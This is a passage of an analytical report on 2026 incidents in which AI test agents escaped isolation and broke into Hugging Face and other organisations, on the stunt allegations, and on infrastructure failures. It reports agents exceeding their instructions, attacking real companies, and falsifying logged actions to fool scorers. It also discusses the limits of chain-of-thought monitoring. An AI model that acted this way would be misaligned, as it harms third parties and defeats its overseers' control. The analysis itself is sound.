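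Tampering with a trusted supplier's official update, as in the NotPetya attack, would be far more dangerous. At Hugging Face, the agents altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but the change never reached a released product. A harmful update to plant software would also have to pass the tests that careful operators run before installing anything, and spread before the supplier withdrew it.

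Fewer things would have to go wrong for an agent to disrupt an exposed controller. An agent that scans thousands of addresses, as Anthropic's research model did, could easily come across one like those in the August warning about Siemens equipment. It would then need a reason to send a command. In most hacking tests, the goal is to find a hidden piece of data, so an agent that got into a pumping station's systems by accident would probably search for the data and leave, though its scanning could disrupt the equipment.

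In tests of industrial hacking, such as AISI's Cooling Tower, the goal is often disruption. If such a test range had an undetected route to the internet, and a real plant had a similar name or layout, a model could stop real machinery by following its instructions. Opus 4.7 made this kind of mistake with a company's name. That is a good reason to require the isolation and human approval that Booz Allen used in its factory tests.

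The harm from one exposed controller would usually be small. If an agent cut off a town of 5,000 people for six hours, the loss would be 30,000 person-hours, less than 2 per cent of the middle estimate for the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. To cause a larger loss, the agent would have to reach many sites or a very important one, and keep the service down while engineers tried to restore it. An agent has no obvious reason to obstruct the engineers unless its task depends on the service staying off.

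Self-spreading code has the greatest potential for harm, but the known incidents provide the least evidence for it. The July agents didn't spread themselves. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded after many of those runs ended on 12 July. A frontier model needs expensive specialised hardware, so it couldn't simply copy itself onto a water company's office computers. But an agent could write an ordinary worm, a small program that runs almost anywhere and keeps spreading after the agent has stopped. The worm would need a weakness that many organisations share, and the agent would have to treat spreading as useful for its task.

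A worm could disrupt a plant without reaching the machines that control it. NotPetya disrupted ports by wrecking ordinary computers. A utility that discovers an unknown intruder may also stop its own service as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did, whatever the intruder intended.

The absence of an outage so far is some evidence that accidental break-ins tend to be less disruptive than deliberate sabotage. The agents were seeking information, and taking information seldom requires stopping anything. But there were only four victims. Even if each break-in had a 50 per cent chance of causing an outage, all four would escape one about 6 per cent of the time. More importantly, nobody has reported that any of the four organisations runs a power, water, transport or communications service. The cases show that unordered attacks can get into real companies, but they are very weak evidence of what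 would happen inside a utility.

There may also be cases that nobody knows about. Anthropic found its break-ins only because it looked for them, about three months after the earliest one. A small utility with no security staff would be even less likely to notice an agent, and if one stopped a pump for an hour, the engineers might well assume a mechanical fault.

### What the developers have changed

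OpenAI shut down the experimental model and locked away its files. It also removed the software server from its test environment and narrowed the routes to the internet. It now requires high-risk tests to run inside two separate layers of network isolation, so one flaw should no longer let an agent out. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July while it investigated. It has promised to monitor its tests more closely and apply stricter checks to the outside companies that help run them.

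The most relevant change at OpenAI may be a new rule for how staff respond to alerts. On 27 June its monitoring worked, but staff decided to let the test continue. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. Some test runs will be wasted as a result, but that seems a small loss compared with the harm of breaking into another company.

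OpenAI has also expanded its automatic monitoring of chains of thought, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and METR found little sign that they were hiding from humans. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for. The method also depends on models continuing to write down their plans. In at least 7 per cent of the records METR studied, agents had falsified some of the logged actions, in small experiments meant to fool the scorer. A model that tried to fool its human supervisors in the same way would be much harder to monitor.

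Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is therefore also changing its training to discourage cheating and to teach models to distrust instructions from unverified agents. METR wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, including how training produced the behaviour. This would help with a weakness in the current evidence, which comes mostly from companies that chose to look for incidents and publish what they found.

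These measures apply to developers' own tests, so they don't cover a hobbyist who gives an open-weight model a difficult goal and leaves it running over a weekend.

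## What it would mean for an attack to be a publicity exercise

When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, some people dismissed the story as a publicity stunt. That phrase can mean anything from a flattering press release to a serious crime. The evidence suggests that the break-in was a real accident and that OpenAI described it in a way that suited the company. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI arranged it. Publicity can still be a motive for attacking infrastructure. In 2024 a group of hackers tampered with water systems in Texas and posted videos of it.

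### Five things people call a publicity stunt

The mildest form of publicity exercise is exaggerating a real accident. Suppose an AI agent gets out of its test environment and guesses the password to a water company's public website, and the developer announces that its model has "breached critical infrastructure". That is arguably true, but the water supply was never at risk.

A company might also run a risky test because it expects newsworthy results. Suppose a developer has invited a television crew to film its agent attacking a simulated power station. The day before filming, an engineer warns that the simulation may still have a route to the internet, but the managers go ahead. If the agent reaches the internet and attacks a real company, nobody will have ordered the attack, but the managers' wish for publicity will have helped to cause it.

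Staging an attack goes further, because someone arranges the intrusion itself. In 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while Andy Greenberg, a Wired journalist, was driving it at 70 miles an hour on a motorway near St Louis. Greenberg had agreed to be the target but didn't know what they would do. They disabled the transmission, and the car slowed to a crawl in traffic on a stretch with no hard shoulder. Nobody was hurt, and within days Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The demonstration probably made a lot of cars safer, but the drivers behind Greenberg had not agreed to take part.

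Some attackers want the public to see them as attackers. In January 2024 a group called the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted videos of someone changing settings on the control screens of water systems in two Texas towns, Muleshoe and Abernathy. Storage tanks overflowed, and the US Treasury later put the loss at tens of thousands of gallons. Attention was a large part of the purpose here too, but the group had no arrangement with anyone at the utilities. That spring it also claimed to have attacked a French hydroelectric dam, but Le Monde found that the hackers had got into a small watermill instead.

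Finally, someone can claim that an attack happened when it didn't. In 2008 Tiversa, a company that searched file-sharing networks for leaked documents, told a medical laboratory called LabMD that it had found a file with details of about 9,300 patients. LabMD declined to buy Tiversa's services, and Tiversa's information later reached the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought a case against the laboratory. In 2015 a former Tiversa employee, Richard Wallace, testified that the company had tried to frighten clients by inventing evidence that the file had spread to identity thieves. Tiversa denied it. The FTC's administrative judge found Wallace credible and dismissed the case. The commissioners overruled him in 2016, and an appeals court threw out their order in 2018 because it was too vague, but neither decision depended on the disputed evidence.

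Real findings can also turn into false claims as people repeat them. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. Some people took this to mean that Mythos had hacked the National Security Agency, but finding a vulnerability is different from breaking in. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes an analyst who dismissed the hacking claim on the grounds that the model would first have had to be physically at the agency's headquarters.

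A false claim can interrupt a service without any hacking. For example, a group could post a picture of a control screen and say it has poisoned a city's water. Even if the picture comes from a training simulator, the utility might turn off the supply for five hours while it checks. If 100,000 people lose their water, the hoax causes 500,000 person-hours without water.

### What OpenAI's critics alleged

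John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made the broadest criticism. In Hindustan Times' *Primarily a PR story*, he argued that by publicly calling its technology dangerous, OpenAI implies that the technology is powerful and deserves large investments and special treatment from regulators. He thinks this campaign began in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI at first refused to release the full model because people might misuse it, such as to produce disinformation.

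OpenAI released the full GPT-2 nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The comparison supports Thickstun's point that warnings about a model can also advertise it. However, the warning about GPT-2 was a prediction, whereas in July 2026 another company had already reported a break-in to law enforcement.

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". The National reports that she had expected somebody to go to prison, and that she objected to the word "partnership" when Hugging Face had caught someone breaking in and then learned it was OpenAI.

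Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, told Straight Arrow that describing AI as "going rogue" lets a company blame its model when it should admit that it bungled an experiment. He added that the story spreads easily because journalists on deadline repeat it.

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who helped stop the WannaCry malware outbreak in 2017, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He thought the real story was that OpenAI had recklessly weakened the models' safeguards, isolated the models badly and not watched them closely enough to stop them.

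None of the four alleges that OpenAI staged the attack, and Thickstun even cites the break-in as an example of what language models can now do. Thickstun mainly complains that OpenAI talks up its models, while Gebru, Klingebiel and Hutchins mostly think it played down its own misconduct, though a company can do both in one press release.

Suggestions of an actual stunt came from elsewhere and were mostly vague. Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asked in its title whether this was "a very bad marketing stunt". Grumbach (2026) compared OpenAI to Genghis Khan, whose horsemen are said to have dragged branches to raise dust and make his army look bigger. Social media users were blunter. One, quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, called the affair "basically a marketing pitch".

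Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, called the idea of a publicity exercise ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and become involved in a police matter. He took the idea that OpenAI gains from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability more seriously, but doubted that the gain outweighs the risk of having a model it can't control. This is a better argument against the claim that OpenAI staged the accident than against the claim that it exaggerated it. OpenAI already bore the risk once the accident had happened, so describing it flatteringly had little downside.

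### How flattering the announcement was

OpenAI's statement of 21 July gave the critics plenty to cite. In the title, OpenAI and Hugging Face "partner to address" the incident. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented, described its test environment as "highly isolated" and encouraged other defenders to apply for access to its models. It didn't mention that agents had crashed one of its servers on 4 July, or that staff had investigated a warning in June and let the test continue. The company called its findings preliminary and may not have connected these events yet.

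Several security specialists disputed the claim that the test was isolated. According to Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian account of TechCrunch's reporting, Martin Boone said that an isolated test should have no physical connection to the internet, and Jake Williams called the lapse a huge failure of control. Their criticism seems fair, because the agents got out through software OpenAI had deliberately given them, though it is easier to make in hindsight.

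OpenAI's statement exaggerated its models' skill less than its own care. Hugging Face had described the intruder as an autonomous system working from start to finish, and had recorded more than 17,000 of its actions, before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concluded that the speed and autonomy were new but the individual techniques were not, and that much of the attack relied on exposed login details.

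The incident also gave Hugging Face a story that favoured the open models it promotes. American commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. GLM-5.2 analysed the records after the agents had achieved their goal, and it didn't identify the culprit, but Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* notes that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, shared posts praising the model as a heroic defender. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, thought the public account was "a little too clean" because both companies came out of it looking good.

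### Accident, exaggeration or staging

Exaggerating an accident doesn't change the computer logs, so we can only identify exaggeration from what the company said about the event. Showing that the event was staged requires a different kind of evidence, about what people wanted beforehand.

| Fact | Fairly described accident | Exaggerated accident | Staged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face announced the break-in first, without knowing the source | Fits well | Fits well | Fits badly |
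| Outside investigators examined the records | Fits well | Fits well | Fits badly, unless someone only left a gap open |
| Other developers had similar incidents | Fits well | Fits well | Makes staging unnecessary as an explanation |
| Training pauses followed | Fits well | Fits well | Fits rather badly |
| The first statement left out earlier warnings and invited applications for access | Fits rather badly | Fits well | Fits well |
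| OpenAI promoted Daybreak to utilities | Fits | Fits well | Fits well |

Someone who stages an event for publicity would normally want to control the first announcement. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, five days before OpenAI published its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company didn't know which model the attacker had used, had hired outside forensic specialists and had informed law enforcement.

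This creates a dilemma for anyone who believes the attack was a stunt. *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt*, a German blog post, quotes J. D. Pressman's version of it. If Hugging Face was in on the plan, it lied to the police. If it wasn't, OpenAI decided that publicity was worth giving another company grounds to accuse it of a crime. Both are possible but much less likely than a badly isolated test.

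Outsiders have also seen much of the evidence. CrowdStrike helped check what the models had done in both companies' networks, and METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the agents' message-passing back to 12 May, two months before the break-in, and shows that they gradually found ways out. The agents debated whether attacking Hugging Face was allowed, which would be hard to reconcile with an order to do it. However, the investigators relied on records from OpenAI, so they couldn't rule out a very elaborate deception.

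It is harder to rule out a quieter kind of staging, in which a manager knowingly left the gap open in the hope of an escape. The best evidence is a New York Times report, relayed by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, that two OpenAI employees had told top executives they were worried about poor monitoring of tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. If the report is right, their motive was the release schedule, which makes OpenAI look negligent but doesn't support the idea that anyone wanted an escape.

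Similar incidents elsewhere make an accident more believable, because they show that such things happen without anyone arranging them. Anthropic found break-ins at three organisations, and OpenAI had a second case. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, a day before the announcement, OpenAI described how a different pre-release model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic also had to admit that it had missed its earliest break-in for months, which is bad publicity even if, as a sceptic could argue, every AI company benefits from looking powerful.

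The incident also led OpenAI to delay some of its largest training runs. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it had paused training, and Astral Codex Ten argues that a company wouldn't invent an incident that forced it to do that. This is a good argument against a planned stunt, unless, as the blog acknowledges, OpenAI might have needed to reorganise its computers anyway. A planner could also have misjudged the consequences. In September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. That delay is weaker evidence about whether the July incident was a stunt, because the reason for it was the new model's failure to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests.

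OpenAI's slow disclosure also fits poorly with staging. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points OpenAI published alongside it. Fortune also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided questions about the incident at a press event a few days earlier. Marcus's *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* (2026) recounts that in late September OpenAI said it had notified "dozens of third parties" about cases in which its models might have bypassed security or disrupted a service. A planned stunt would have had little need to involve so many others, some of them government bodies.

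Together, this evidence makes it very unlikely that anyone ordered an attack on Hugging Face, and unlikely that anyone deliberately neglected a gap. There is good evidence of exaggeration, at least of OpenAI's competence.

### Selling Daybreak to the utilities

OpenAI sells protection against the kind of attack its agents carried out, and this encourages suspicion more than any other fact. Its security programme, Daybreak, gives vetted organisations AI models that search for software flaws and help repair them. On 3 September, eight days after it called the July break-in a "warning shot", OpenAI promised $1 billion of help to organisations that protect essential services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to groups including water and grid operators, and warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months.

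Altman has also made the case to power companies in person. TRT Haber's *OpenAI CEO'su Altman, elektrik şebekelerinin güvenliği için enerji şirketleriyle görüşüyor*, which relays a Politico report, describes a meeting in Colorado Springs where he presented Daybreak to utility executives and raised the possibility of working together. ZeroLive's *OpenAI meets with utility leaders on grid risks from rogue AI*, which draws on the same report, lists the leaders of Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern Company and NextEra among those present.

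However, OpenAI launched Daybreak before the break-in. It introduced Daybreak on 11 May as a rival to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, and expanded it on 22 June with new tools described in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). With so many dates in the story, a few are bound to fall close together, so it may be a coincidence that an agent left the first note on OpenAI's internal server on 12 May, one day after the launch.

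A company that already sold a security product would probably promote it after a famous attack, whatever the cause, so the promotion is only weak evidence that the attack was staged. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of promotion is 95 per cent if the attack was staged and 80 per cent if it was an accident. Someone who began with a 5 per cent suspicion of staging should then raise it to only about 6 per cent. Promotion would raise the suspicion much more only if it were unlikely after an accident.

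The charge of exaggeration fits Daybreak much better, because OpenAI gains customers if utilities fear AI attacks. Its warning may still be true, since government agencies that sell nothing have given similar ones, but a utility should check OpenAI's estimates of the danger against those of someone with no product to sell.

The offer may also be smaller than it sounds. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Announced $1B in Defensive Tools for Water Utilities*, points out that the $1 billion consists of product credits and subsidised access. If it were all credits, and each dollar of credit cost OpenAI 40 cents to provide, the pledge would cost the company at most $400 million. OpenAI also says that the utilities at its second meeting serve more than half of the US population, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that this only measures attendance.

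The help may still be useful. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and support. It says some teams used this help to check their systems and confirm repairs without interrupting the water supply. But Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that many utilities also lack staff who understand the physical systems they are defending. State regulators also often limit how much of their technology spending power companies can recover from customers.

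### Who would gain from staging an attack

An AI developer that staged an attack for publicity would gain attention, investors and perhaps customers, but it can get most of those legally. When two OpenAI models solved AISI's simulated Zero Energy network, the company got headlines without a break-in at any real organisation. Staging an attack would add some drama, but the company would risk prosecution. Hutchins notes that American hacking law depends on whether someone knowingly broke in. A company could therefore defend itself by arguing that a break-in was accidental, but it would lose that defence if it had planned the attack.

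A developer would also have to keep the plan secret. If 20 employees knew, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of telling somebody, the chance that at least one would talk would be 64 per cent. The warnings that reached The New York Times suggest that OpenAI's employees are willing to talk.

For a small security company, the possible gains from an attack can outweigh the risks. It may have few employees, little reputation to lose and a product that sells only when people are frightened. Paras Jha and Josiah White ran a company that protected customers against floods of malicious internet traffic. They also helped to build Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers that produced such floods. According to the journalist Brian Krebs, who exposed them, they attacked organisations and then demanded money or tried to sell them protection. Both pleaded guilty in 2017. Tiversa's alleged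 method, inventing evidence of a threat, did not require an attack.

Activists need attention more than other attackers do, and those who live abroad may have little fear of arrest. But boasting about an attack produces evidence, as the Texas videos did by showing which control systems the group had reached. In July 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on two people it identified as the group's leader and main hacker.

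A state may want a rival government to notice an attack while the public remains unsure who did it. The shutdown of a small British power plant in July 2026 might have been such a show of capability. A state can also hide behind activists. American prosecutors alleged in 2025 that Russian military intelligence had founded and funded the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn. Foreign prosecutors can seldom reach a state's own hackers, so the state's main risk is that the rival mistakes the demonstration for the start of a larger attack and retaliates.

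Activists and states are therefore the most likely to attack infrastructure for attention. Large AI developers have the most capable models, but they also have the most to lose from staging an attack.

### How a harmless stunt could do harm

People who plan a harmless stunt can misjudge the equipment. Suppose a security company persuades a waterworks manager to let an AI agent stop a spare pump for one minute on camera. The agent stops the main pump by mistake, and the sudden pressure change cracks an old pipe. If 20,000 people go without water for a day, the loss is 480,000 person-hours, more than a quarter of the middle estimate for the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid.

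People who don't know about the stunt can make it worse. An operator who sees an unknown intruder may shut down the whole plant as a precaution, and a neighbouring utility may do the same. If the company doesn't admit responsibility quickly, officials may blame a hostile government.

Other people can also reuse the tools after the stunt is over. Jha published Mirai's code in 2016, apparently so that investigators who found a copy couldn't assume it was his, and others soon adapted it. That November a British hacker, Daniel Kaye, used a version that tried to take over routers belonging to Deutsche Telekom's customers. He wanted to add the routers to his network and didn't mean to cut anyone off, but many of them failed, and about 900,000 customers had trouble with their internet, telephone or television service. That is about four times as many customers as lost power in Ukraine in 2015.

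An AI agent would make a stunt less predictable. Miller and Valasek chose each thing they did to the Jeep and could stop when Greenberg was in trouble. The July agents kept finding routes nobody at OpenAI had planned for, and some continued after noting that they were exceeding their instructions.

A legitimate demonstration can still be dramatic. In 2007 the Idaho National Laboratory used computer commands to wreck a 27-ton diesel generator, and CNN later broadcast the footage. No customers depended on the generator, and the laboratory controlled the site. Booz Allen's factory tests were similarly isolated, and a person approved the risky actions. At a working plant, the organisers would also need engineers beside the equipment who could stop it by hand, and an agreed way to tell staff and the emergency services that an alarm was part of the demonstration.

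The Jeep researchers took an important precaution by telling the manufacturer about the flaw months in advance so that it could prepare a fix. But they were wrong to demonstrate the hack on a public road, because they could have made the same point on a closed track.

Permission has to come from everyone with authority over the target. In 2019 Iowa's court administrators hired two security testers to try to break into courthouses, and a county sheriff arrested them because the building belonged to the county. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. A waterworks could have the same problem if an outside contractor manages its controllers.

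## How often infrastructure fails without an attack, and how failures are mistaken for attacks

An AI-enabled attack would have to do a great deal of damage to stand out among the failures that happen anyway. Bad weather causes the worst days on the North American power grid, and technical faults cause most large telecom outages in Europe. In a 2025 accident, people in Spain and Portugal lost about 300 times as many total hours of electricity as people in Ukraine lost in the 2015 attack on its grid. The frequency of ordinary failures is also a reason not to assume an attack when a service has just failed and nobody knows why. Several failures that officials or the public first took for attacks turned out to be contractors' mistakes.

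### The usual causes

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) has the most detailed figures on North America's high-voltage grid. NERC, which sets the grid's reliability rules, scores each day by how much generation, transmission and customer supply the grid lost. It links all of the ten worst days from 2020 to 2024 to the weather. The worst day, during the Texas freeze of February 2021, scored 26.1, and the tenth worst scored 4.1.

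On the 19 most extreme days for transmission lines in 2024, weather other than lightning knocked out more than six times as much capacity as any other cause. Vegetation, failed substation equipment and lightning came next, followed by "foreign interference", which covers birds, kites, vehicles and other objects that touch the lines. NERC counts vandalism, terrorism and other malicious acts in a separate category, which was not among the top five. Deliberate damage of every kind, physical or digital, therefore took out at most about a tenth as much capacity on those days as the weather did.

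European telecom companies report their most significant outages to national regulators, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, counted 168 for 2021. About three fifths were system failures, such as broken hardware and faulty software updates, and 23 per cent were human errors. Malicious acts caused 8 per cent, or about 13 incidents, double the share in 2020. The malicious category includes stolen cables and burnt phone masts, so cyberattacks alone probably caused a smaller share.

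Counting the incidents reported to the US Department of Energy makes sabotage look like one of the grid's main problems, although storms account for far more of the total hours people spend without power. Power companies have to file a form called OE-417 when more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour or longer, but they also have to report vandalism, threats and suspicious activity that cause no outage. In 2022 they reported more than 160 physical attacks, threats and similar incidents. They report only a handful of cyber events in most years.

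Physical attacks have also done more harm to American electricity customers than cyberattacks have. In December 2022 somebody shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some of them for four days. In the best-known cyber event on the US grid, in March 2019, an attacker repeatedly crashed a renewable energy company's firewalls. Its operators lost contact with some wind and solar sites for up to five minutes at a time, but the sites kept generating.

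Waterfall Security, a company that sells protection for industrial sites, counted 76 cyberattacks worldwide in 2024 that had physical consequences. Most were by criminals seeking a ransom, and many of the victims were manufacturers. The count includes companies that stopped their own machinery as a precaution. It relies on public reports, so the true number is higher. The count suggests that cyberattacks that stop physical equipment are no longer very rare, although attacks that stop a public service for many people still are.

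Ordinary failures can also destroy equipment. Utility Dive reports that, according to NERC, a 300-megawatt battery plant overheated during routine testing in January 2025 and was a total loss. If that had happened during a cyberattack, people would probably have cited it for years as damage caused by the attack.

### The Iberian blackout and the CrowdStrike outage

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, power stations disconnected to avoid damage, and the disconnections pushed the voltage higher still. The final collapse took seconds. A Spanish government inquiry found that too few power stations were available to control the voltage that day, and that some of those available did less than the rules required. Investigators found no evidence of a cyberattack, although a Spanish judge had opened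 an inquiry into possible sabotage the day after the blackout.

About 55 million people live in the affected area, and most had power again by the next morning. If the average outage lasted ten hours, people lost about 550 million person-hours of power. Averages of eight and twelve hours would give 440 million and 660 million. Press reports linked at least seven deaths to the blackout, some from the fumes of a home generator. Spain's main employers' federation estimated the cost at €1.6 billion, and analysts at the bank RBC put it between €2.25 billion and €4.5 billion.

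The table compares this with two other American outages and the attack on Ukraine. It assumes 2.5 people per customer, and an average outage of two days in Moore County and one day for the more than 2 million Texas customers who lost power because of Hurricane Beryl.

| Event | Cause | Estimated person-hours without power |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Cyberattack | 1.7 million |
| Moore County, December 2022 | Gunfire | 5.4 million |
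| Hurricane Beryl in Texas, July 2024 | Storm | 120 million |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Loss of voltage control | 550 million |

The estimates are rough, but no reasonable change to the assumptions would move Ukraine close to the bottom two rows. A few rifle shots seem to have caused more person-hours of outage than six months of work by skilled hackers, mainly because engineers couldn't fix the damaged equipment by closing a switch.

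On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers around the world with a faulty update to its security software, which many companies use. The update made the software look for a 21st piece of data where only 20 existed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Nearly all the machines were working again after about ten days.

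Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and some US emergency call centres had trouble taking calls. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

Like NotPetya, the CrowdStrike outage shows how many organisations can fail at once when they depend on the same software. A hostile update could also erase data or resist repair, which CrowdStrike's didn't. Power and water supplies kept running almost everywhere during the outage. The small controllers that run pumps and circuit breakers don't use Windows, so an update of this kind can't crash them directly.

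### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The 2026 ground stop came a day after a large Microsoft outage. The Los Angeles Times' *Is everything just broken?* (2026) reports that the outage is believed to have affected many millions of people, who lost email and other services. Microsoft said an earlier network upgrade had introduced the problem, which surfaced only after a more recent change.

On Friday 13 November, at about 3:30 pm Eastern time, radar and radio links became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that handle high-altitude air traffic over the United States. At 3:54 pm the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered every airport to hold departures, according to Burns, in *“Not Another 9/11” DHS Secretary Refuses To Rule Out Cyberattack*. It lifted the order at 8:15 pm. The halt lasted about four hours and 20 minutes, and Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead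 of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, calls it the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Controllers still had some radio frequencies and radar feeds, and every aircraft landed safely. Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained* reports that at least 827 flights diverted, 670 of them back to their departure airports. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day but said the ground stop hadn't directly caused all of them. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* cites a lower figure of 9,132 cancellations, along with 7,030 delays, from the tracking site FlightAware.

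Nobody has published an estimate of the person-hours lost. If 12,000 cancelled flights would each have carried 100 people, and each person arrived 12 hours late, the loss was 14.4 million person-hours. The 100 and the 12 are guesses. An hour in an airport is less serious than an hour without heating, but this is still a large disruption by the standards of known cyberattacks.

Many people suspected an attack. A traveller at Chicago's O'Hare airport told the Associated Press that the week's events had made her wonder about one. Hindustan Times' *FAA employee explains possible cause of nationwide ground stop on flights* reports that an unnamed FAA employee guessed the problem had "AI type implications" and wouldn't rule out a cyberattack.

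The theory about AI had some basis. Sunnucks reports that on 10 November, three days before the failure, the FAA had introduced an AI platform to help with operations at 22 regional centres. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied that the platform was responsible. People who blamed "rogue AI" could have meant that this platform had overloaded the network, which would have been an ordinary failure of new software, or that a stray AI agent had broken in, which would have been an attack that nobody ordered, like the one on Hugging Face. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, rejected both explanations when he said the agency saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related", as The Tribune's *Don't believe so* reports.

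The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told reporters that with so many cyberattacks taking place, you always had to assume this might be one. That is sensible advice for responders, because they lose little by checking for an intruder and could lose a lot by not checking. But it is a poor guide to how likely an attack is, because even a million cyberattacks a day could include almost none that ground a country's aircraft.

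The evidence against an attack was reasonably good by the end of the weekend. Ma (2026), in *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have*, reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and other agencies joined a call soon after the trouble began. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said they saw none of the chatter or "footprints" that normally go with a cyberattack. The network also recovered once L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked traffic from two sites.

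The official explanation changed as the investigation went on:

| Date | Source | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Duffy | Old switches and routers had become overloaded; he couldn't say why |
| 15 November | FAA | Two sites were producing about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds |
| 30 November | L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a switch from copper to fibre made this worse |
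| 1 December | Bedford | A technician had configured and installed a router badly |
| 2 December | Duffy | The router was wrongly configured and nobody was monitoring the network well enough |

The fullest account is the one Bedford gave to a House subcommittee. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a new router at El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He came back on 13 November and again had difficulty. He didn't know that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault, which prevented the router from configuring itself properly. He eventually forced the installation through, setting off a flood of messages that spread from a backup copper line through the network to the control centres.

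These explanations describe the same flood and differ mostly on who was to blame for it. L3Harris said it had asked the router's manufacturer for a software change. The manufacturer said the device had worked as the installer configured it. Duffy told senators that the equipment wasn't defective, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. He was also asking Congress for another $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. All three had a stake in who was blamed. But L3Harris has never claimed that a foreign government attacked its network, though that would have been a much better excuse.

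Ma reports that a second router, in Amarillo, Texas, started flooding the network at the same time as the one in Arkansas, although technicians had upgraded the Texas site weeks earlier. Bedford's account explains how the Arkansas router failed but not why the Amarillo router also flooded the network. Hanson notes that L3Harris mentioned neither site in its statement.

By early December the FAA had not published a final report, and Bedford described his findings as preliminary. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, including possible misrepresentations about testing. Duffy also said L3Harris hadn't handed over its network logs, which the company disputes. Any new facts are much more likely to change who is blamed than to reveal an attacker.

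More failures of this kind are likely even if nobody attacks. AVweb reports that 68 earlier installations went ahead without incident, but the FAA plans to convert more than 3,600 routers. If one installation in a hundred went wrong, there would be about 36 faulty ones, and the network would have to keep each fault from spreading.

### Deleted files and a burnt-out pump

The previous nationwide halt, on 11 January 2023, also led people to suspect hackers. The system that sends pilots notices about hazards had failed, and the FAA held departures for about an hour and a half. indy100's *Every US flight grounded and conspiracy theorists are in heaven* collected posts that blamed Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping or a cover-up. The White House said there was no evidence of a cyberattack "at this point". Rose, Kim and Chappell (2026) recall in *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*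 that the FAA later traced the failure to contract workers who accidentally deleted critical files while trying to synchronize the live database with its backup.

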